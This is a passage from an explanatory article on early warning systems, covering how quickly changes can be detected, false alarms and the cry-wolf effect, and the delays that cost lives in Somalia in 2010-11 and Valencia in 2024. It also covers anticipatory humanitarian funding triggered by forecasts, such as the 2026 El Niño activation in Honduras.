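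Suppose an instrument on a volcano gives one reading a day. While the volcano is quiet, the readings vary around an average of zero with a standard deviation of 1. When magma starts to rise, the average increases by 0.5 and the standard deviation stays the same. A single reading of 1 is weak evidence that magma is rising, because readings that high are common in both conditions.

A standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence. For each reading, the observatory calculates how many times more likely that reading would be if magma were rising than if the volcano were quiet. It adds the natural logarithm of this number to the total, and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. In this example, a reading of *x* adds 0.5*x* − 0.125. The total tends to fall by 0.125 a day while the volcano is quiet and to rise by the same amount once magma is rising. The observatory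 issues an alert when the total reaches a level chosen in advance.

Raising that level by 1 makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer, because the total is a logarithm. It also delays a true alert by about eight days, the time the total takes to rise by 1. This gives an approximate rule:

delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / information gained per observation

The information per observation is half the square of the shift in standard deviations, so a shift of 0.5 standard deviations gives 0.125. The table shows the delay, in observations, for two sizes of shift.

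| Average time between false alarms | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 observations | 37 | 9 |
| 1,000 observations | 55 | 14 |
| 10,000 observations | 74 | 18 |

Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds the same delay, about 18 observations for the smaller shift. Doubling the shift cuts the delay to a quarter. Using a more sensitive instrument, or several instruments with independent errors, is therefore often better than changing the alert level.

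The rule is accurate only when false alarms are very rare, and it overstates the delay at the settings in the first two rows. For CUSUM with a shift of 0.5, a closer approximation gives delays of about 15 and 31 observations instead of 37 and 55. Making false alarms ten times rarer still adds a similar delay, 16 observations. Both calculations assume that the observatory knows the size of the shift in advance and that the readings are independent. Real delays tend to be longer if the assumed shift is wrong.

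The time available limits how sure an observatory can be before it issues an alert. Suppose an eruption comes 25 days after the magma starts to rise. If the observatory accepts one false alarm every 100 days, it gets about ten days of lead time on average. If it accepts only one every 1,000 days, it would need about 31 days to detect the change, so its alert would usually come after the eruption.

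### Earthquakes that grow during the warning

Earthquake warnings are an extreme case because the whole process takes seconds. Instruments near the fault detect the first waves, and an electronic alert can reach a distant city before the strongest shaking does. But large and small earthquakes start in much the same way, so seismologists have to wait while the break spreads along the fault to learn that an earthquake will be large. The shaking is already travelling outward during that wait.

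Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, calculated the longest warning physically possible. They imagined a system that always detects an earthquake's location and current size accurately and without delay, but cannot predict its final size. Users choose the strength of shaking at which they want an alert, expressed as a percentage of gravitational acceleration, with light shaking at about 2% and very strong shaking at about 20%.

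For a user 65 km away who wants an alert only at 10%, the system needs about 18 seconds to detect that a magnitude 8 earthquake is developing. The waves that carry most of the strong shaking travel at 3.5 km a second and arrive after about 19 seconds, which leaves almost no warning.

A more favourable case is a magnitude 8 earthquake that starts off the coast of northern California and breaks the San Andreas fault southwards towards San Francisco. The table shows when the system could alert the city.

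| Shaking that triggers the alert | Alert, after the earthquake starts | Magnitude by then | Warning time in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 seconds | 7.0 | 48 seconds |
| 5% | 38 seconds | 7.4 | 33 seconds |
| 10% | 54 seconds | 7.6 | 19 seconds |
| 20% | 67 seconds | 7.7 | 8 seconds |

Waiting to learn whether the shaking will be very strong uses up 40 of the 48 seconds, which leaves eight seconds of warning, and people would have even less time in practice. In an example from Minson and colleagues, the system takes two seconds to send the alert and the user needs three seconds to act. That person would have time to get under a desk, but not to do anything that takes ten seconds.

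An alert at 2% comes early but is usually unnecessary for someone worried only about damage, because most earthquakes stop growing before they become dangerous. It therefore suits people whose actions are cheap and easy to reverse. A train operator can slow the trains and resume normal service if the shaking turns out to be weak. A factory that loses a day's production with each shutdown might prefer to wait, but the warning would then often come too late.

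Once the size of an earthquake is known, shaking in one place can still easily be half or twice the predicted strength. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (2019), Minson, Baltay Sundstrom and colleagues found that correct alerts would not be the most common outcome even with accurate magnitude and location estimates. They concluded that the best overall strategy is to issue alerts even when the expected shaking is far too weak to cause damage, which produces many false alerts but few missed ones.

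### Whether more time saves more lives

*Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (2008), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, examined how lead time affected casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2002. Warnings reduced injuries by more than 40% at some lead times. Deaths fell as lead time increased to about 15 minutes, but longer lead times brought no further reduction. According to a student paper by Rumer Chatwin that reviews the study, tornadoes with more than 30 minutes' warning were as deadly in the model as those with no warning.

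One explanation is that people need only a few minutes to reach a basement or an inner room, so extra time does not make them safer. Another is that they use the time to do something dangerous. In Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*, Simmons worried that people might try to escape by car, where a tornado is much more likely to kill them than at home. In one outbreak in Oklahoma and Missouri, eight of the 23 people who died were in cars, but nobody knew whether they had been trying to escape.

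The pattern could also arise without long warnings doing any harm. A tornado that stays on the ground for an hour gives towns at the end of its path a long lead time, and it tends to be unusually violent. Simmons and Sutter controlled for characteristics of the tornadoes, but such controls are imperfect. Few tornadoes kill many people, so a handful with long lead times could strongly affect the result. The researchers also had no information about how the victims died, so they could not tell whether the extra time failed to help or added to the deaths.

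Other research supports the value of warnings more clearly than that of very long lead times. An earlier analysis by Simmons and Sutter found that the share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35% to 60% after the United States installed Doppler radar, and that expected deaths were 45% lower. Their later study, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), found that lead times and false alarms affected casualties by about the same amount. Chatwin reports that the 2008 study's findings on whether longer lead times affect deaths were inconclusive.

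The 15-minute figure applies to people who can shelter where they are. A hospital moving patients, or a family leaving a mobile home for a public shelter, may need much longer. A 30-minute warning could give them time to do so, but an average over all tornadoes could hide that benefit.

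## Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

Many forecasters fear that false alarms make people less likely to act on the next warning. This idea is called the *cry-wolf hypothesis*, after Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy who cried "wolf" until the villagers stopped coming. To test it properly, researchers would have to give the same warning to two similar groups, one of which had experienced more false alarms, and compare what they did.

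False alarms also waste the time of people who respond to them, even if those people keep trusting the warnings. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion annually. These figures overstate the disruption if many people carried on as usual during the warnings. People who ignore a warning lose no time if it is a false alarm, but they are unprotected if the hazard arrives.

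Ignoring a warning can also be sensible. A farmer who used to think that 80% of drought warnings were right, and has learned that only half are, should stop taking any precaution with a cost-loss ratio of 60%, meaning one that costs 60% of the loss it would prevent. Ignoring warnings is a mistake when they are still worth acting on. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, estimate that the villagers in the fable made this mistake. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the cost-loss ratio is 10%, so the villagers should have kept coming even if almost nine in ten cries were false.

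### Evidence that false alarms weaken the response

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect in the laboratory by telling volunteers to expect an electric shock and then cancelling it. In his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, he reported that they were less afraid when he threatened them again. But fear in a laboratory only roughly predicts whether someone will leave home before a hurricane.

Much of the evidence from real warnings concerns tornadoes in the United States, where about three-quarters of warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. When the local ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12-29% higher and injuries 14-32% higher. They controlled for tornado strength, lead time and other factors, but had no data on whether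 people took shelter. False alarms may be more common where tornadoes are hard to see, which could also make those tornadoes deadlier.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 residents of counties that had tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, asking them within a month of each event what they had done. Where a county's false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. The researchers believed this was the first direct statistical evidence linking false alarms to people's responses, and they urged caution until others had confirmed it.

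False alarms may also reduce trust in forecasters. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the US National Weather Service. It also linked lower trust to weaker intentions to respond to future warnings. Forecasters who reduce false alarms by missing more tornadoes may therefore gain little trust.

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) describes an online experiment with people in the UK. The researchers randomly assigned players to an accurate forecasting system, one prone to false alarms or one prone to misses. Random assignment avoids the problem that people in different places differ in many ways. About 58% of warnings were false in the false-alarm group, compared with 25% in the accurate group. Each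 player played ten rounds, each representing a season. In each round, they had 500 points, saw the forecast probability of an extreme season, and stated how much they would pay for full protection.

Players who had experienced more false alarms offered less for protection when they received a warning. This cry-wolf effect was small compared with the effect of the stated probability, and players still offered more when the forecast risk was higher. But the forecasts in the false-alarm group exaggerated the risk, so players who discounted them were partly correcting an error. Players who had experienced more misses offered more for protection, even when they received a warning, which is the opposite of what Ripberger and colleagues would predict.

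### Studies that found little or no effect

In 1996, hurricanes Bertha and Fran both led to evacuations of the South Carolina coast but came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied how residents responded to these repeated evacuation orders. Trainor and colleagues cite their work among several studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that found no cry-wolf effect.

The largest survey on tornadoes also found no evidence that false alarms make people ignore warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, analysed answers from about 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states, including 995 who lived in mobile homes. In the average participant's county, almost 88% of tornado warnings over the previous five years had been false alarms. Neither a county's share of false alarms nor its number of warnings predicted whether participants said they had taken protective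 action. The difference between this result and that of Trainor and colleagues is probably too large to be due to chance, and more likely reflects whom the researchers asked and how.

Lim and colleagues also asked how participants would react to a false alarm. About 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% would second-guess them. Participants reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. But 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. Taking time to do so is harmless before a drought but could use up most of the lead time before a tornado.

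In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20%. The researchers varied the probability of a freeze at which a computer recommended salting. The analysis covered 354 students, each of whom made 60 decisions.

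| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | Share of advice to salt that was a false alarm | Average trust (1 to 6) | Agreement with the advice, relative to people who did not see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust increased as false alarms fell, but at the 40% threshold people's decisions no longer matched the advice more often than those of people who had not seen it. The missed events may have discouraged them from following it. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change how often people followed the advice or the quality of their decisions. The experiment covered only a narrow range of false alarm ratios, so it provides little evidence about how responses differ between a system that is usually right and one that is usually wrong.

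### Why the results differ

People often have little idea how many false alarms they have experienced. Participants in the survey by Lim and colleagues estimated their local false alarm ratio at 39% on average, less than half the true figure, and their estimates barely correlated with the true ratios. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict these ratings after controlling for other factors, but it did predict behaviour. People could form a habit of ignoring warnings without knowing the ratio, or residents of high-ratio counties may be less likely to shelter for some other reason.

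Studies that use perceived false-alarm ratios are also hard to interpret because people's perceptions may depend on how closely they follow warnings. Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to report taking action, as were people who thought the alerts were accurate. Those who follow warnings closely may notice more false alarms and also take shelter more often, in which case the result doesn't show that false alarms encourage people to act.

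People's stated intentions are also weaker evidence than their actions, because it is easy to tell an interviewer that you would follow the next warning. Reports of past behaviour are better, but people may misremember what they did, so it helps that Trainor and colleagues interviewed residents within a month.

Researchers and the public count different things as false alarms. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm is, the largest group described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning with no good reason behind it, such as a mistaken sighting or a lie, and 7% described a siren that was faulty or being tested. South Carolina's residents could see that Bertha and Fran were real hurricanes that had hit their neighbours. In contrast, Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, Washington, where a dam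 alarm has repeatedly gone off when there was no flood. One resident said she would now wait to find out if an alarm was real. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time, but nobody joined him.

It is hard to tell from a single disaster whether false alarms made people ignore warnings. After deadly floods in Texas in 2025, some experts suggested that frequent alerts had made people less responsive, according to Gizmodo's *Warning Fatigue Might Have Made Texas Floods Deadlier*. This is plausible, but some people may not have received an alert or understood it. Without knowing who received which warnings, nobody can tell how many people ignored one because of earlier false alarms.

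In June 2026, hundreds of people in Wellington, New Zealand, evacuated before a forecast of dangerous swells. A buoy recorded a wave of about 10 metres, but damage on shore was limited, and the media asked whether officials had overreacted. *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, 2026) argues that such disputes are often more about trust in government than fatigue with warnings. Two months earlier, before a cyclone, one mayor had refused to join neighbouring councils in declaring an emergency and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. If this argument is right, a lower false alarm ratio may do little to persuade people who already distrust the institution issuing the warnings.

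### How many people need to heed the looser trigger

The basic cost-loss rule assumes that everyone heeds every warning. Roulston and Smith extend it by letting the share of people who heed warnings depend on the false alarm ratio. Raising the probability threshold for warnings reduces false alarms, so more people heed each warning, but more events occur without a warning.

In their simplest version, the share who heed warnings equals the threshold. If forecasters warn at a probability of 30% or more, 30% of people act. Suppose that forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that acting costs almost nothing compared with the loss. The ordinary rule would then be to warn at almost any probability, but hardly anyone would listen. With a threshold *t*, the average loss that warnings prevent, as a share of L, is:

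*t* × (1 − *t*²) / 2

This is highest when *t* is 1/√3, or about 58%. Roulston and Smith point out that the UK Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather. That seemed too high under the ordinary rule, because the cost-loss ratio for severe weather is often low.

The best threshold for issuing a warning depends heavily on how quickly false alarms make people stop responding. In a version of the model where people tolerate more false alarms and the cost-loss ratio is 1%, about 40% of people heed warnings issued at a 1% threshold, and 79% heed those issued at 30%. Raising the threshold from 1% to 30% cuts the average cost by about half. But if people respond only to near-certain forecasts and such forecasts are rare, changing the threshold saves less than 5%, because people would ignore most warnings anyway. Roulston and Smith chose these response curves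 for illustration and acknowledged that the real relationship between false alarms and response was poorly understood.

We can use the drought programme described earlier to calculate how many people would have to heed the looser trigger for it to cost less than the stricter one. With a drought loss of $4 million, the looser trigger costs $20 million over 40 seasons and the stricter one $22 million, if everyone uses the seed. The table shows what the looser trigger costs if some people ignore it.

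| Share who heed the looser trigger | Cost if the programme buys seed after every warning | Cost if ignored warnings cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20.0m | $20.0m |
| 90% | $22.4m | $21.2m |
| 80% | $24.8m | $22.4m |
| 50% | $32.0m | $26.0m |

The programme has to buy the seed before it knows who will plant it, so the looser trigger is cheaper than a fully heeded stricter one only if more than about 92% of people heed it. If only half do, it costs as much as never acting. Roulston and Smith instead assume that nobody pays for a precaution they do not take, which would lower the break-even point to 83%. If a drought costs $10 million, the break-even points fall to 77% and 71% respectively.

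Some people will also ignore warnings from the stricter trigger. If 90% heed them, its cost rises to $23.6 million, and the looser trigger costs less as long as more than 85% heed its warnings. Half of the looser trigger's warnings are false alarms, compared with a third of the stricter one's. If the link that Trainor and colleagues found between false alarms and taking any protective action applied here, this difference would reduce the share who respond from 90% to about 87%, and the looser trigger would still cost slightly less. With their larger estimate for sheltering, the share would fall to about 80%, and the stricter trigger would cost less. Farmers planting seed may behave differently from families sheltering from tornadoes, so the programme would need to measure how its own recipients respond.

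### When officials are too afraid of a false alarm

Fear of a false alarm can lead to more deaths than the false alarm would. The Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz began erupting at about 3 p.m. on 13 November 1985, according to Scientific American's *November 13, 1985*. Most of the 25,000 inhabitants of Armero, a town 48 km away, were still there at 11 p.m., and many were asleep. Volcanic mudflows destroyed the town that night, and the disaster killed about 23,000 people in all.

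Nevado del Ruiz had shown signs of unrest for a year before the 1985 disaster, but the government was unwilling to accept the economic and political damage of an early or unnecessary evacuation. In *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, Voight (1990) blamed the disaster on "cumulative human error", including indecision and bureaucratic short-sightedness, rather than on faulty technology or bad luck.

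Even a large cry-wolf effect would not usually justify waiting in such a case. Suppose that 90% of a town of 25,000 would obey a first evacuation order, but only 70% would obey another after a false alarm. If officials wait and the volcano erupts, 22,500 people who would have left are in danger. If they evacuate the town and no eruption follows, 5,000 more people will be in danger in the next eruption. Even if a later eruption were certain, evacuating now would put fewer people in danger on average whenever the chance of an eruption now was above 18%. If the false alarm reduced obedience by only two percentage points, the threshold would be about 2%. The direct cost of an evacuation would raise these thresholds, but officials should count it separately because it is not evidence that people will ignore later warnings.

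When Nevado del Ruiz erupted again four years later, a successful evacuation meant that nobody died, according to PreventionWeb's *A lesson in vulnerability*.

### Ways to limit the loss of trust

Telling people the probability has the best experimental support. When LeClerc and Joslyn added the chance of freezing to advice given at the 20% threshold, agreement with the advice rose from 1.11 to 1.20 times that of people who had not seen the advice. The average expected cost of a decision fell from $1,050 to $991 (the lowest possible was $920). Raising the threshold to 30% without giving the probability reduced the cost only to $1,033, which was not a statistically significant change.

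However, a low probability on its own can discourage people from taking a worthwhile precaution. In an earlier version of the road-salting game, the cost-loss ratio was 17%. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, people who saw the probability salted less often than people who saw only a temperature forecast. Giving both a probability and a recommendation therefore seems best. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) also found that combining the two preserves most of the benefit of giving probabilities.

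US forecasters have raised the threshold for issuing tornado warnings. Since 2012, false alarms have fallen, but so have lead times and the share of tornadoes with a warning. Simmons said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that forecasting skill had not changed and that fewer false alarms might still save lives. Simmons and Sutter's results support the claim about saving lives only if the link between false alarms and deaths is causal.

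Explaining afterwards what happened could help people tell a near miss from a baseless warning. Trainor and colleagues note that nobody routinely tells the US public that a tornado warning was a false alarm, or why. Eaves and colleagues recommend reviewing each emergency publicly, as in California, and involving communities in setting the thresholds for action. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also recommends openness to reduce scepticism. The evidence that explanations help is weaker than the evidence for stating probabilities, because it comes mostly from surveys, and people who trust forecasters may be more willing to accept their explanations.

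Tiered alerts reserve the most urgent message for the most likely events. The drought programme could send advice at the looser trigger and distribute seed only at the stricter one. Farmers would then have reason to take the higher level more seriously, since a smaller share of its warnings are false alarms, while the lower level would still give some notice of two droughts that the stricter trigger misses. However, people may learn to ignore everything below the top level, and few studies have tested whether the extra levels on US tornado warnings make people more likely to respond.

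Even when a warning is correct, some people act in vain, and smaller warning areas reduce their number. A tornado usually damages only a small part of a county, so a warning for the whole county disturbs many people who were never in its path. Since 2007, the National Weather Service has drawn tornado warnings around the threatening storm instead of along county lines. This clearly reduces needless disruption, but it is harder to show that it makes people more likely to act. A smaller area also leaves less margin if the storm changes direction.

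If the first precaution takes little time or money, people lose less in each false alarm and may be less likely to resent the warning. The relief that tornado survey participants reported is consistent with this, since sheltering at home usually takes minutes. But Lim and colleagues did not compare less demanding precautions with more demanding ones, so the case for starting with a less demanding one rests mainly on the cost-loss rule.

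## Turning alerts into action

People can trust a warning and still come to harm. The message may arrive too late or contain no instructions, or they may not have the money to leave. Governments and aid agencies face similar obstacles, such as budgets they can spend only after an emergency declaration.

### From hearing a warning to acting on it

In a 1990 review for the US government, the sociologists Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen divided a person's response to a warning into steps. People have to receive the warning, understand it, believe it, decide that it applies to them, confirm it and then act. The order can vary, but someone who does not complete every step stays unprotected.

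Suppose a phone alert reads only "Flood risk in your area". A tourist may not understand the language. A resident may wonder whether "area" means the street or the whole county, see a dry road outside and carry on with dinner. Even someone who takes the alert seriously has to guess whether to go upstairs or drive away, and driving in a flood can be fatal.

*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) reports a simulation using that message, in which only 42% of participants took the recommended action within 20 minutes. Most of the others ignored the alert, were unsure whether it concerned them, or waited for confirmation. In a separate pilot, older people and those with limited language skills were less likely than average to comply. The 42% is weak evidence about real floods, because a simulation puts nobody in danger and Lim was testing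 a replacement for such messages.

Mileti and Sorensen found that a good warning covers five things: who is sending it, what the hazard can do, which places are in danger, how much time is left and what to do. A familiar sender makes the warning easier to believe, and the name of a street or river helps people see that it concerns them. With an instruction such as "go to the second floor before 7 p.m.", they don't have to work out the safest action under pressure.

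All this takes space, and until 2019 phone alerts in the United States could contain only 90 characters. The limit is now 360. In experiments by a team that included Mileti, people who read much longer messages understood them better and said they were less inclined to put off acting, but the experiments did not measure their actual behaviour.

People can use up much of the lead time confirming a warning. They look outside, turn on the television and phone relatives. Researchers call this "milling", and it is sensible when some warnings are wrong. Officials can shorten the delay by putting the details in the first message and having the police, broadcasters and local leaders repeat the same instructions.

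Some people believe a warning but cannot afford to act on it. Before floods in Pakistan's Khairpur District in 2025, WFP and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) gave poor households money as well as warnings. A daily labourer in the district recalls having no savings during earlier floods and says the money helped her family escape this time (allAfrica, *As a Mighty El Niño Deepens Global Hunger, Early Action Pays Off*, 2026).

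### What an organisation needs

An organisation can respond to a forecast only if somebody has the authority to act before any damage is visible. It also needs money it can spend within the lead time and a plan for who will receive what. One named person should be responsible for the decision. If three offices could each send an alert, all of them may wait for the others, and each can later say the job was someone else's.

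Two disasters show what happens when some of these are missing. The organisations had months to act in Somalia in 2010-11 and hours in Valencia in 2024.

### Somalia, 2010-11

In August 2010, forecasters expected La Niña. FEWS NET and FSNAU, the famine-analysis groups that also issued the 2022 warning, began telling donors that a bad rainy season was likely.

| Date | What the analysts reported | What donors and agencies did |
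|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | La Niña would probably reduce the next rains | Little changed |
| January 2011 | The rains had failed and 2.4 million people were in crisis | Funding stayed low |
| March 2011 | Famine was possible if the April to June rains also failed | Funding stayed low |
| 20 July 2011 | Famine had begun in two areas of the south | The UN roughly doubled its appeal to about $1 billion, and aid grew quickly |

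The epidemiologists Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson later estimated that the crisis in Somalia caused about 258,000 deaths between October 2010 and April 2012. About half of those who died were children under five. Many of the deaths occurred before famine was declared.

The analysts were right and donors received their reports, but the donors did not decide to pay for a response in time. Many waited for a declaration of famine. An area qualifies as a famine only when people are already dying at a very high rate, so a donor who waits for the declaration is certain to be late.

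Donors had reason to hesitate because the armed group al-Shabab controlled most of the south. WFP had suspended work in much of the area in January 2010 after threats and demands for payment. US law made it a crime to support the group, so aid agencies feared prosecution if fighters taxed or stole their food. In *Managing Famine Risk* (2013), a report for Chatham House, Rob Bailey argued that governments saw an immediate political risk in sending aid that al-Shabab might capture, and could expect little credit for preventing a famine because nobody would see what they had prevented.

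More money might have achieved little, because agencies could not reach the people who needed it. That is probably part of the explanation, but the obstacles shrank soon after the declaration. The United States relaxed its restrictions within weeks, and agencies then used Somali traders and money-transfer companies to get cash and vouchers to more than a million people. The United States and the agencies could have prepared these changes in March, when the analysts first warned of a possible famine.

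### Valencia, October 2024

On 29 October 2024, floods killed more than 220 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. The national weather agency, AEMET, had issued its highest level of warning that morning.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 7.30 a.m. | AEMET issues a red warning for part of the province |
| About noon | The flow in the Poyo ravine passes the alert level, then falls for several hours |
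| About 1 p.m. | The regional president, Carlos Mazón, says that the storm should weaken by about 6 p.m. |
| 5 p.m. | The regional emergency committee meets |
| 6.43 p.m. | The river authority emails that 1,686 cubic metres of water a second are passing through the ravine |
| 8.11 p.m. | The regional government sends an alert to phones across the province |

The alert came more than 12 hours after the red warning and almost an hour and a half after the email. By then, water from the ravine had already flooded Paiporta and other towns. The alert told people to avoid travelling in the province. It did not tell them to go to an upper floor or stay out of basement garages, where some of the victims died.

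AEMET's red warning was for about 180 mm of rain in 12 hours, but the town of Turís received more than 770 mm that day. Even so, the forecast was good enough for the University of Valencia to cancel its classes the evening before. The university could decide this for itself, and would have lost only a day of teaching if the forecast had been wrong.

Officials failed in deciding when to warn the public and what to tell them. The investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, concluded in 2025 that the alert was late and its content mistaken, that the deaths could have been avoided, and that the regional government was responsible for protecting the public. She placed Salomé Pradas, the regional minister in charge of emergencies, and Pradas's deputy under formal investigation. Mazón announced his resignation that November.

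The regional government blamed the river authority, which had sent no email between about 4.15 and 6.43 p.m. about the ravine's rising flow. Good data on the ravine would have helped, but the judge pointed out that officials had other evidence, including emergency calls and television pictures of floods further inland.

A rule written in advance could have avoided the delay. If the regional government had committed to sending an alert whenever the flow in the ravine passed the alert level, it would have sent one at about noon. By 4 p.m. the flow was falling, and the alert would have looked like a false alarm. But a phone message costs little, so under the cost-loss rule it is worth sending even when a flood is unlikely.

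### Releasing money without a new decision

In both disasters, people had to make a difficult decision after the warning arrived. With anticipatory action, an agency and its funder make most of that decision at a calmer time, by agreeing on the trigger, the actions and the money before the season starts.

In the UN's plan for drought in Honduras, for example, a forecast of low rainfall releases money from the Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), a pool of donations that the UN's relief chief controls. OCHA's *Anticipatory Action* (2026) describes a trigger based on ECMWF's rainfall forecasts for two southern departments. On the fifth of the month, a data centre run by OCHA checks the forecast automatically. If the predicted rainfall is below the threshold, the centre sends an email, and CERF sends letters of approval to four UN agencies whose projects and budgets it has already reviewed.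 WFP gives out cash, FAO supplies seed and animal feed, and the other two agencies work on water, nutrition and health.

The UN's most senior official in Honduras can still suspend the plan in exceptional cases, after consulting the government and the agencies. But someone must now decide not to act and explain why, which was not required in Somalia or Valencia.

The Red Cross version works on a smaller scale. A national society writes an *early action protocol*, and IFRC sets aside money for it in an emergency fund. Part of the money pays for preparation every year, whether or not the trigger is reached. The method is not limited to weather, and IFRC's *Honduras* (2026) describes a protocol for a sudden movement of migrants. The fund allocated 549,995 Swiss francs to that protocol, including 358,980 (65%) for stockpiles and annual readiness. This spending matters because a society without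 stock or trained volunteers cannot do much with money that arrives ten days before a disaster.

In the UN version, agencies have to fund their own preparation because CERF does not usually pay for it, which limits how many can take part. CERF's totals for pre-arranged financing of anticipatory action are commitments, not payments (CERF 2025). A fund can commit $4 million to a plan for years without spending any of it, and money it has paid out may take months to reach a family.

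### Whether early help works better

Five days before the July 2020 floods peaked in Bangladesh, WFP sent about $53 to each of some 23,000 households along the Jamuna river. *The importance of being early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found that this cash improved welfare during the flood and three months afterwards, and reduced the loss of assets. In an earlier version of the study, households that received it were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood.

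WFP did not choose the recipients at random, so some of the difference may have existed before the payments. The study also mainly compares families who received cash with families who did not. Poor families benefit from $53 at most times of year, so this comparison cannot show how much of the benefit came from paying before the flood.

To measure the value of speed, researchers have to give two groups the same amount of cash at different times. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this kind in Bangladesh and Nepal. It tested whether cash within days of a flood does more good than the same cash months later, or only brings the same benefit sooner.

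WFP reports that in Nepal, the households that received cash early had significantly better food security just after the floods and bought more protein-rich food. By the second round of interviews, their advantage in food security had faded, but they were still eating more meat. In Bangladesh, WFP found significant short- and medium-term effects on well-being, which it measured through food security and mental health.

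The benefits of early cash in Nepal may have faded for at least two reasons. The money may have run out, so that families ate better in October but no better in December. The comparison group was also due to receive the same sum later, which would make the two groups look more alike even if early payment had spared some families weeks of hunger. To tell whether early payment is better overall, researchers need to add up welfare over the whole period and look for losses that later cash cannot repair, such as a cow sold cheaply or a child taken out of school.

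The trial compares payment within days of the flood with payment months later, so it provides good evidence for paying quickly but weaker evidence on whether cash has to arrive before the flood. This matters for funders because a programme that pays two days after a flood can base its payments on which villages were flooded. ALNAP, a network that collects evaluations of humanitarian work, describes this as a possible trade-off between fast help and precise targeting.

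Results for other hazards are mixed. Before the Mongolian winter of 2017-18, the Red Cross gave herders cash and supplies for their animals. Clemens Gros and colleagues compared the recipients with similar herders and found that some kinds of livestock survived better but others did not. WFP cites studies of drought in Niger and of floods and storms in Nigeria as further evidence of benefits. WFP also runs many such programmes, so independent replications would be valuable.

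WFP's own example from southern Africa is much weaker evidence. In an interview carried by allAfrica (2026), the WFP climate expert Richard Choularton said that during the 2015-16 El Niño, food consumption scores fell by 2% in a Zimbabwean district that received early help and by 35% in a neighbouring district. A comparison of two districts cannot separate the effect of the help from that of a local storm, a better market or a richer population.

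### Why comparison groups are hard to find

Researchers cannot choose when to start a trial of anticipatory action, because it has to wait for a forecast. The registered design for the Nepal study, *Impact Evaluation of the Pilot Forecast-based Financing in Nepal*, covered two river basins, "or a single basin depending on trigger activation". The researchers had to prepare without knowing where the trial would take place, or whether it would happen that year.

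If the forecast is a false alarm, the trial measures only the effect of giving people cash in a normal season. Leaving those trials out would exaggerate the average benefit, because a programme also spends money on false alarms.

Withholding help from people in the path of a flood is also hard to justify. Two reasonable solutions are to pay the comparison group later or to choose recipients at random when there is too little money for everyone. Neither is easy to arrange in the few days before a flood, so researchers need to agree on the method with the agency beforehand, along with the trigger. In most activations nobody does this, and the agency has to compare recipients with whoever is available, as WFP did in Lesotho in 2024.

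### The first triggers of the 2026-27 El Niño

The current El Niño is the largest test of anticipatory action so far. Some of the money was released very early. In Honduras, the forecast for May to August reached the activation threshold on 5 March 2026, according to *Anticipatory Action Honduras 2026 Activation* (2026). The latest official US forecast then still favoured neutral conditions in the Pacific for mid-year. A plan that waited for forecasters to declare El Niño would have started in June, after the main planting season had begun.

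The agencies were lucky with the timing. They had finished revising the plan only the day before, and the UN's relief chief gave it final approval on 13 March, eight days after the forecast reached the threshold. OCHA had set the trigger to start action about one year in three, so the activation did not in itself indicate an exceptional drought.

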